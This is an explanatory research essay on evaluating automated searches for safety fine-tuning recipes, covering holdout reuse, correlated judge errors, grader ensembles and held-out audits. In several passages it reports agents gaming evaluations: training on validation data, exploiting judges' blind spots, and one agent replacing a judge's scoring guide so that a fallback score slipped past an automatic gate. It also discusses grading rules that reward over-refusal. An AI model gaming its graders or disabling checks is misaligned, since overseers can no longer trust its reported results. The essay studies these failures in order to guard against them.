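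Blum and Hardt tested the adjustable version on a simulated competition with 4,000 hidden labels. The majority-vote strategy quickly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard but produced only a small bias on the Ladder, even after they adapted the strategy to it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original. The contest had little overfitting to correct, so this test mainly shows that the Ladder didn't disrupt an ordinary contest.

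A test needs more protection when several agents work in parallel. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one competitor has several accounts, the Ladder needs test items in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their results, like the five in each of Chen and colleagues' main searches, resemble one competitor with five accounts. Using a single Ladder for the whole team avoids this problem because all the agents then receive the same limited feedback.

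### How much feedback a search needs

A search can do as well with limited feedback as with full scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus search for better training methods on eight datasets, from image classification to reward modeling. In one condition, the agents received ordinary numerical scores. In the other, a stricter form of the Ladder told them only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with numerical scores, or slightly better, on held-out data.

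The ordinary searches showed no overfitting either. Bertran and colleagues say this is because good strategies are simple. A fresh agent that received only the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (fragments of text, often whole words) could match 38 of 41 improvements to within 5%. A description that short can't contain much information about particular validation examples.

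These searches used at least 5,000 validation examples per dataset, which is far more than most safety benchmarks have. Bertran and colleagues' bound shows how much this matters. For a given improvement under one-bit feedback, the error is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where N is the number of feedback sequences that could have led to that improvement and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. They allow 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divide a total failure chance of 5% equally among the seven. With 5,000 examples, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 200 prompts, about the average size of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, it is 12 and 23 points. Actual errors would usually be much smaller, but a guarantee that wide can't separate the leading recipes.

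The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, usually because the agents had trained on the validation data. A fresh agent given a 128-token description and no validation data failed to reproduce the result at all 38 of these checkpoints, but also at 6 of the other 64, so a failed reproduction was a sensitive but imperfect sign of overfitting.

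That check would not catch a recipe that exploits a judge's blind spot. For example, if a judge overrates apologies, another agent could easily reproduce the recipe and its inflated score from the short description "Train the model to begin every answer with an apology."

Limiting feedback too strictly can also block real progress. In Hu and Tang's experiments on instructions, requiring statistically significant improvements greatly reduced the gains on one task. Bertran and colleagues' version of the Ladder didn't have this problem, perhaps because it accepted any improvement, however small, and used much larger validation sets. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is often harmless because researchers already behave a little like the Ladder, reacting only when a result clearly beats the previous best.

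### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that can answer questions about any candidate, not just report the best score so far. It uses two sets of data from the same source, one that the researcher can study freely and one that the evaluator keeps hidden. In a recipe search, these could be random halves of a large collection of safety prompts.

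1. The researcher proposes a quantity to measure, such as a model's refusal rate, and the evaluator computes it on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the evaluator returns the result from the visible set. The researcher learns only that the hidden result is close to it.
3. If they differ by more, the evaluator returns the hidden result with some random noise added. It also deducts one from a fixed budget.
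4. When the budget is used up, the evaluator stops answering.

The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so the researcher can't locate the hidden result by testing many slightly different candidates. The noise provides *differential privacy*, a guarantee that changing one hidden example would barely change the probability of any answer. The researcher therefore learns almost nothing about individual examples and can't tailor a model to their peculiarities.

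Questions whose answers agree on the two sets don't use up the budget. The evaluator can therefore answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. An agent that keeps overfitting to the visible set will use up the budget quickly.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated a visible set and a hidden set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 attributes per example and labels chosen by coin flip. Their simulated researcher looked for attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both sets and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, yet this one scored above 63% on both sets. The researcher had used the hidden set to choose the attributes, so it was no longer an independent check.

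With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were related to the labels, the researcher still found a good classifier. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they support the method in practice, but its formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

### A biased judge behind a hidden test

The Ladder and the reusable holdout help keep a score on the hidden prompts close to the score the same grader would give on an unlimited supply of similar prompts, but they don't stop that score from diverging from true quality.

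The narrative-style recipe in the earlier example appeared safer than the plain one but was less safe. The judge would make the same kinds of mistakes on every set of prompts, so with a large enough test set, the Ladder would accept the narrative recipe as a clear improvement. The harm rates on the visible and hidden prompts would be nearly the same, so Thresholdout would return the misleading result without using any of its budget.

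## Combining several graders

When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of response, a hidden test set doesn't help, but adding more graders might, because they may not make the same mistake. How much they help depends on how often the graders are wrong about the same responses.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose k graders score every recipe. Each grader's error varies between recipes with variance s², and the errors of any two graders have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r s². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

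variance of the average error = [k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s² (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging five graders with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single grader's. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average keeps 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, or 68%, of that variance. Adding graders shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below 60%. In general, averaging k graders whose errors have correlation r reduces the variance as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which is about 1.5 for these five.

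In the earlier example with 64 recipes and unlimited prompts, the winner's expected true lead was 3.3 points with one imperfect grader and 4.7 points with a perfect one. Averaging five graders of the same quality as the imperfect one would raise the lead to 4.3 points if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the lead would rise to only 3.6 points, and adding more such graders could not raise it above 3.7.

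Averaging also preserves any bias that all the graders share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored diagnoses and was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The median of the three scores was not clearly better than the mean, because the models agreed closely. The researchers therefore calibrated the jury on 300 expert scores. In a sweep, such strictness would change which recipes pass a fixed threshold.

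### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Researchers first tested this idea against overoptimization with ensembles of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted OpenAI's synthetic experiment to open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled pairs of responses, and five much smaller proxies were trained on those labels. The proxies shared pretraining and data and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

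The five scores were combined in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last rule penalizes responses on which the graders disagree.

For best-of-n over responses, with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). Combining scores by taking the minimum or penalizing variance prevented any decline in the gold score, but taking the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the final quality. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did lower it.

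In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and a more varied set of reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they diverged on the responses that optimization favored. When two of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't.

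Some ensembles combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The results are for best-of-n with the largest ensemble members, using 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| How the scores are combined | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
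|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Every ensemble did better, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. Averaging the scores worked best here, although the cautious ways of combining them did slightly better with the smaller summary models.

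Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all ensemble members shared. About 8% of responses in the dialogue data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the model's responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All members gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores or penalizing disagreement could not prevent them.

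The kind of error the reward models made may explain Coste and colleagues' larger gains. Greater diversity can't, since their ensemble members varied only in fine-tuning seed. Their gold model defined true quality, so any trait it overrated counted as good. Many of the proxies' remaining errors probably came from limited data and flipped labels, and such errors can vary with the seed and so differ between ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all learned from the same human preferences. In the summary data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every ensemble member extended that preference far beyond the lengths in the data.

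The two studies also measured gains after different amounts of selection. Coste and colleagues compared final scores after very heavy selection, past the point where single proxies gave their best results, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests stopped at 64 candidates. Both studies used ensembles to select responses or train a single policy, so neither measured how well an ensemble chooses among recipes.

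Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one model with three scoring layers reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. The members of such an ensemble share nearly all their weights, so combining them is unlikely to remove errors that come from pretraining or the preference data.

### Judges from different developers

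Replacing five copies of one reward model with the best prompted judge from each of several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate.

Two studies measured this for panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better response in each pair, and 300 of the pairs came from a safety dataset.

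| Panel and task | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Five open-weight judges, safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69.0% |
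| Six frontier and five open-weight judges, safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71.3% |

On 300 safety pairs, a vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was slightly less accurate than the three judges were individually, on average. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight judges made the vote more accurate, because the weaker judges made different mistakes. The two votes differed by only about ten pairs, though, and the three frontier judges alone did better on a more general set of pairs. Some of the answers counted as shared errors on the safety pairs may also reflect doubtful reference labels.

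In Kohli's study, the best single judge matched the panel on this task and beat it on three others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46.

Different kinds of graders can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper type of rubric grader. The study could not establish whether the cause was shared training, unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

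Errors that come from instability may overlap less. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined verdicts on clear items that changed when they shouldn't have. For any two of its judges, both changed their verdict on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did. The paper treats this low overlap as approximate independence, but the overlap expected from independent judges depends on how often they change their verdicts. If two independent judges each changed 10% of their verdicts, the overlap would be only about 5%. If three judges each change their verdict on 10% of items independently, their majority vote changes on fewer than 3%.

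A developer who overlooks shared errors can also be overconfident in a small difference between recipes. Five judges grading 400 prompts produce 2,000 verdicts but still cover only 400 prompts. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges on repeated samples of 100 pairs. In one category, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

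### Panels that rank whole models

These correlations are for errors on individual items. A recipe sweep depends on the correlation between graders' errors in each recipe's average score, which may differ. Errors in the average mostly reflect consistent biases, such as underrating harm in stories. If the graders share those biases, their errors could be more correlated across recipe averages than across individual items.

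*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested a panel of five judges on whole systems. The judges compared responses from nine systems in 4,000 pairings, and the researchers checked the resulting rankings against human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, the two best judges each put two in the wrong order, two others each got six wrong, and the worst got 15 wrong. The majority vote got four wrong.

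The vote was therefore worse than the best judges but better than most of the panel. A developer without human votes wouldn't know which judge to trust, and price was a poor guide. Two low-cost judges agreed with people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic did. A panel can protect the developer from picking a bad judge, even when it is less accurate than the best judges.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) is closer to a comparison of safety recipes. It compares fine-tuned models with and without a safety patch, using different judges to score the same responses. For models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, replacing a three-judge majority vote with a single judge could erase or reverse the measured safety gain. This is a good reason not to rely on one arbitrary judge, but it doesn't show that the majority was right.

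Close agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are measuring quality, because judges with the same bias would also agree. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, four judges ranked models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper suggests that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, which is plausible.

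### Mean, vote or minimum

Suppose five judges each label a response safe or harmful. A developer can average the labels, take a majority vote, or take the minimum, which counts a response as safe only if all five judges do. Averaging reduces one judge's error but doesn't remove it. If one judge overrates a recipe by 10 points, the average is still 2 points too high. A majority vote can catch harm that one or two judges miss, and the minimum catches harm even if only one judge recognizes it.

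Taking the minimum also accumulates false alarms, which favors over-refusal. Judges rarely flag a plain refusal, but any one of them may flag a harmless, detailed answer to a sensitive question. Suppose each of five judges accepts every refusal, wrongly flags 10% of safe answers and misses 10% of harmful ones, independently of the others. Then 41% of safe answers get at least one flag (1 − 0.9⁵), while only about 1% are flagged by a majority. The table compares two recipes on 1,000 sensitive prompts, each of which a good model could refuse or answer safely.

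| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 600 | 860 |
| Safe answers | 400 | 80 |
| Harmful answers | 0 | 60 |
| Safety score, mean | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Safety score, majority vote | 99.7% | 94.0% |
| Safety score, minimum | 83.6% | 90.7% |

The minimum rule selects recipe B, which refuses more often and also gives more harmful answers. If all five judges made identical mistakes, every rule would give the scores in the mean row. Correlated mistakes therefore reduce both the benefit of voting and the harm from using the minimum.

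A developer could instead average each judge's scores for a recipe and take the lowest of the five averages. This avoids accumulating false alarms from separate responses. But if one judge is the strictest about every recipe, its average is always the lowest and the other four have no effect. The scores also need a common scale, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to reward-model training that kept scores centered near zero. Without it, a minimum or median would have been meaningless. The bias toward refusal weakens if one grader measures whether the model answers harmless prompts, since a recipe that makes the model over-refuse then gets a low minimum.

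Majority voting can favor refusal too if the judges tend to reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges strict enough to teach the models to abstain also rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about these capitals. After training, the two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of held-out questions about former-state capitals they had known.

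The KL penalty used in training didn't prevent this problem. Accuracy and the overall abstention rate didn't reveal it, because the models abstained less on other questions. The experiment used reinforcement learning on factual questions, not selection among safety recipes. In one attempt with a refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so Yue and Vance leave open whether safety training has the same problem.

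More elaborate voting rules have helped little. In Kohli's tests, weighting judges by their accuracy improved the vote on sentence pairs by 0.2 points. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts, but a developer needs trusted labels to know which cluster to remove. They also used about 100 labeled examples to choose a voting rule for each of eight factuality datasets, and the result was plain majority every time.

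### Fixed rules beside a judge

A fixed rule works so differently from a judge model that its errors may offset the judge's. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* found that phrase matching counted too many refusals because it flagged standard disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers, while small judge models counted too few because they missed indirect or partial refusals. However, the study's human check covered only ten prompts. Averaging two graders whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 leaves only 25% of the error variance. But in *Beyond a Single Direction*, a phrase list missed most refusals, so a developer can't count on the errors canceling.

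*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that a simple check for whether an answer contained the reference text ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, although the check was much less accurate on individual answers. Matching against a list of refusal phrases is less dependable for ranking fine-tuning recipes, because different recipes can teach models to phrase refusals differently.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, rule-based graders often rejected correct answers, while model-based graders were more accurate on fixed test data but easier to exploit during training. It recommends combining the two when no rule is accurate enough alone. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that simply adding a rule's score to a reward model's score worked poorly, but using the rule to anchor the reward model's score worked better than model-based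 graders alone.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) uses rules to make the final decision in a production system where AI agents rewrite other models' written instructions without changing any weights. One experiment tried to improve a judge that rated code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. At first, the judge's scores exactly matched 46.3% of the reference scores. Over four rounds of rewriting, which included tighter definitions and limits on scores for known defects, agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. A final round required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

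Wahi concludes that constraining how a judge works helps more than giving it better advice. The evidence is weak, since the final version improved on the starting one by only three directories out of 54. People had scored just 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on those scores had labeled the rest. The failure of the four rewrites is better supported, though it also comes from one judge on one small test.

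In Wahi's other loop, a judge reviews each proposed change to a model's instructions. Before the judge sees a change, a program limits the number of edits and examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format is intact. If the change fails any check, the judge can't approve it. After an accepted change, the program measures the pass rate again and reverses the change if the rate has fallen. In about 50 iterations, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals, six of them because the pass rate fell.

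No comparison run omitted these checks, so the 13 events aren't enough to tell how much the checks improved the final result. In some of the tests, a judge also determines the pass rate, so that judge's errors can still affect a mechanical comparison of two pass rates.

One of the 13 events is a doubtful success. An agent replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the scoring program could no longer read the judge's output. A fallback rule then gave every item a score of 3. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's earlier scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Wahi lists the incident among the rejections, but says elsewhere that the automatic gate accepted the change and only a human audit caught it.

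The setting is also narrow. Nine of the ten test suites concern contracts and compliance documents, the tenth concerns code quality, and all the models come from one family. None of the experiments selects among safety fine-tuning recipes. Wahi lists judge errors that have no mechanical check, such as treating a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term. A safety judge that misses harm in a story makes the same kind of error, because detecting the harm requires understanding the text.

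## Checking the winner with a grader that took no part

A panel of graders can't check its own choice, because its scores won't reveal mistakes that all its members share. A held-out grader can reveal them if it makes different mistakes.

### Separate tests for searching, choosing and checking

In their ten main searches, Chen and colleagues gave each test one job. These were the tests for deception:

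| Job | Test | Who used the results |
|---|---|---|
| Rank recipes during the search | Three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | The agents |
| Choose among the leaders | DeceptionBench | The researchers, after the search |
| Check the choice | The Petri audit | Nobody used them to choose |

The agents' briefing mentioned a hidden benchmark but didn't name it, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading its data. Each hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the search benchmarks with different material, because a fix for a model that lies under pressure may not help one that lies because the user told it to. For power-seeking, the hidden benchmark used unseen text-adventure games, and for hallucination it used a different dataset. For privacy, it was the part of PrivaCI-Bench about European data protection law, which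 is a weaker check than a benchmark by different authors because another part counted in the search.

For each of the ten faults, the top recipe on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers hadn't used that benchmark to pick the recipe, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate this result. If the search gains had no effect outside the search benchmarks, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and the chance of ten wins would be 1 in 1,024. But the count doesn't show how much of each gain carried over. A hidden benchmark can also share a flaw with the search benchmarks. The hidden benchmark for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT, and a model can also raise its score there by refusing more of everything.

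From the leading recipes, the researchers chose the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark and audited it with Petri in conversations of one, three and five turns. Petri's improvised scenarios share no format with the benchmarks. The chosen recipe was safer than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. They also ran the chosen recipes on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. This helps rule out a lucky training run as the explanation, because the larger models had to be trained from scratch with the recipe.

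### The best of 150 attempts

The search scores should be treated with more caution. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best recipes with ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best recipe scored higher on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. But Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

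The formula for the winner's curse gives a rough upper limit on this bias. Suppose three benchmarks measure a fault, each as noisy as RAGTruth, where chance error was about 7 points of headroom. Their average has an error of 7/√3, or about 4 points. The highest of 150 normal draws is about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so if all 150 recipes were equally good, the winner's score would be about 11 points too high on average. Real differences between recipes make the bias smaller.

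According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. A bias of several points would hardly matter near the top of that range but would be a large part of the 26%. On deception, one search reached 82% and several averaged 85%, which shows that the method reliably finds high-scoring recipes. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, though, because each search contributes its own highest score.

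### Auditing the whole leaderboard

Beating the untrained model is a weak test for a recipe that has already beaten about 150 others. Chen and colleagues also audited recipes from lower on the leaderboard for two faults. They ranked every recipe that passed the capability gate and had a positive score, picked four at different ranks, and ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each, where a lower rating means safer behavior.

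| | Untrained model | 1st percentile | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winner improved the model by 6.6 points and the middling recipe by 6.2. On deception, the winner did no better than the middling recipe. The lowest-ranked recipe had a slightly positive search score but made the model significantly worse on deception than no training, so a slightly positive score was not evidence of a safer model.

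The deception result doesn't show that true quality fell near the top. The winner's rating was 5.65 ± 0.61 and the middling recipe's was 5.42 ± 0.64, so the margin of error on the difference is √(0.61² + 0.64²), or about 0.9. The winner could be anywhere from about 0.6 points safer to 1.1 points less safe than the middling recipe. Reducing the margin to 0.25 would take about 1,200 audits of each recipe.

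Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations but say they haven't run the experiments that would distinguish them. The search benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which higher scores no longer correspond to anything Petri measures. The models may be close to the safest behavior they can reach, since they are small and the training runs were short. Or the improvement may continue in proportion to the logarithm of the search score, which looks like flattening on a linear scale. Only the first explanation is a form of Goodhart's law. Adding more varied benchmarks to the search would help test the first explanation, and running the same recipes on larger models would help test the second.

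Chance probably contributes as well, since the order of similar recipes near the top of a leaderboard depends more on luck.

Another experiment in the study shows that choosing between two winning recipes by search score can select the one that does worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches but allowed agents to train only recipes that a judge model rated surprising. On sycophancy, this restricted search reached a higher score than the ordinary one, but its winner did worse on Petri and was only just safer than the untrained model. On power-seeking, the two searches reached similar scores, but the restricted search's winner was far safer in the audit. Each condition had only one search, so these results provide little evidence about whether requiring surprising recipes helps.

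### New questions, probably the same judge

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier automatic search with a weaker check. The search starts from one example of an unwanted behavior. An agent proposes kinds of question that might trigger the behavior, and a generator writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless questions of each kind. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 kinds. The system sets aside about a tenth of them, preferably the most unusual, or five to six kinds with 100 to 120 harmful questions.

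A second agent then tries one fine-tuning recipe after another, changing the data mixture, learning rate and other settings based on earlier results. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 iterations for each of three faults: sycophancy, political bias, and jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one request. They chose the best recipes by their results on validation questions of the same kinds as the training questions, and reported how those recipes did on the kinds of questions the system had set aside.

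This check can detect a model that has learned to answer only the kinds of question it trained on. But the same system wrote both sets of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently graded the answers to both, since it is the only judge that Zhang and colleagues mention. It could therefore miss the same kinds of error in both sets.

The external benchmarks are more informative, because other researchers wrote them. The recipe for reducing sycophancy, applied to Qwen-2.5-7B, left a failure rate of 5.3% on A3's own held-out questions. On a public sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different behavior, so the gap between them doesn't measure grader error, but a reader who saw only the 5.3% would think the fault was nearly gone. On a public test of political neutrality, where higher is better, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%.

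Whether a test is held out depends on which search is being checked. Zhang and colleagues used the public sycophancy benchmark as an outside check, but Chen and colleagues' agents optimized their recipes for two parts of it.

### A search and a headline from one audit

When Chen and colleagues applied their method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they used Petri both to guide the search and to report the result. The winner's result of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, therefore has no independent check.

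Claude Sonnet 5, which ran the search, could create training data but could not change the training method. Its winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison covers only the ten faults in the audit, while production training has to achieve much more. Anthropic also notes that Petri is a proxy for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

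Public benchmarks like those used in the main searches could have provided a separate check. Some may be too easy for a model this capable, but even a few harder ones would have shown whether the improvement extended beyond Petri.

### Degrees of independence

These checks differ in how much they change from the original search. The table lists the changes roughly in order of increasing independence.

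| What changes | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, from the same source | Luck with the original prompts | Fit to the format, and all consistent judge errors |
| Format or type of scenario | Fit to the original format | Errors of a judge used in both tests |
| Judge, from another developer | Errors peculiar to the original judge | Errors that most judge models share |
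| Human labels instead of a judge | Errors that judge models share | Human errors, and harm too rare to appear in the sample |

A strong check uses both a new judge and new prompts. If a new judge, or even a person, rescores the winning recipe's responses from the search, the result still partly reflects the recipe's luck with those prompts.

By this standard, Petri was a fairly independent check on the main searches. It used new scenarios in a new format, and many of the search benchmarks used fixed rules or specialized classifiers instead of a general judge model. But Claude Opus 4.8 designed the recipes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and rated the audits. Models from the same developer may have similar standards for what counts as a safe answer. The ban on training with text from larger models reduces this risk because the small models couldn't be trained directly on Claude's answers, but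 the agents still chose the data and templates. A judge from another developer could rescore the existing Petri transcripts at little cost.

### Rescoring with a judge from another family

Two studies from 2026 tried this kind of rescoring, though neither swept over safety recipes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, trained a small Qwen model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a job-search query. A larger Qwen model provided the reward, and a Llama model with stricter instructions rated the queries afterwards. The table compares five versions of the reinforcement learning with the starting model, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first row, a fixed rule also gave the lowest reward to queries that copied text from the profile.

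| Training method | Gain, Qwen judge | Gain, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the copying rule | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| RLOO | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GRPO without the rule | 0.09 | −0.04 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge, Qwen, overstated the best method's gain by a factor of 2.4. The true inflation may be smaller, because the starting model already scored 0.595 with the Llama judge, compared with 0.282 with Qwen, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the remaining room, the gain is 37% with Qwen and 27% with Llama. The judge's instructions also changed along with the judge, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

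The last row is harder to dismiss because the Qwen judge rated that model better than the starting one, while the Llama judge rated it slightly worse, by a little more than the study's margin of error. Still, both judges ranked the same method first and the same two methods last. A developer choosing among these five methods would have picked the same one with either judge, but would have expected a larger improvement with the training judge.

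Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, where they optimized the instructions of an agent that writes reports with citations. The search used OpenAI judges and 24 validation tasks, on which the reward rose by 0.202. On 500 tasks about new topics, with the same judges, it rose by only 0.079. But when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 of the new tasks, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the true gain was larger, but the rescoring gave no sign that the OpenAI judges had inflated it.

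The drop from 0.202 to 0.079 was more likely due to luck on a small validation set than to memorization. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of memorized answers to training questions, but when Lumer and colleagues tested the instructions on those exact questions, the gain was only 0.090, so the memorized answers had added almost nothing. A gap between the search score and the held-out score can be a sign that the search score is inflated, but finding the reason takes another experiment.

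### How a held-out grader loses its independence

Each time a developer uses a held-out grader to choose among recipes, the winner's score on that grader becomes a less independent measure of quality. Suppose the shortlisted recipes are equally good and the hidden benchmark has 200 prompts, which gives the standard error of 2.9 points mentioned earlier. The winner's score will then overstate its quality by about 2.5 points on average if it was the best of three recipes, 4.5 points if it was the best of ten, and 7.7 if it was the best of 150. This is why a developer needs to keep the shortlist small, and why Chen and colleagues treat the hidden benchmark as a validation set for the recipes it helped to choose and use Petri as the test.

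Repeated checking can have the same effect, even if the developer checks only one recipe each time and no agent sees the held-out results, because those results determine when the developer stops. Suppose every winner is bad and each has a 10% chance of passing the held-out check. A developer who changes the search and tries again after each failure has a 52% chance of accepting a bad winner within seven rounds.

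A developer can replace used prompts with new ones, and methods such as the reusable holdout allow more checks on the same set of prompts. But if several rounds of checking have favored recipes that a judge overrates, the developer needs a different judge or human labels.

Published research can also leak some information about a hidden test into the search. Chen and colleagues' agents began with a survey of methods, datasets and benchmarks for each fault, and the hidden benchmarks were public. Researchers may have published some of those methods because the methods did well on these or similar benchmarks. This leak probably matters much less than direct feedback from the hidden test, but a private test would avoid it.

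### A protocol for checking the winner

A developer could combine these precautions in the following way.

1. Before the search, reserve a held-out grader with its own prompts, and write down the size of the shortlist and the rule for choosing from it.
2. When the search ends, fix the shortlist. Add the untrained model and a recipe from the middle of the leaderboard for comparison.
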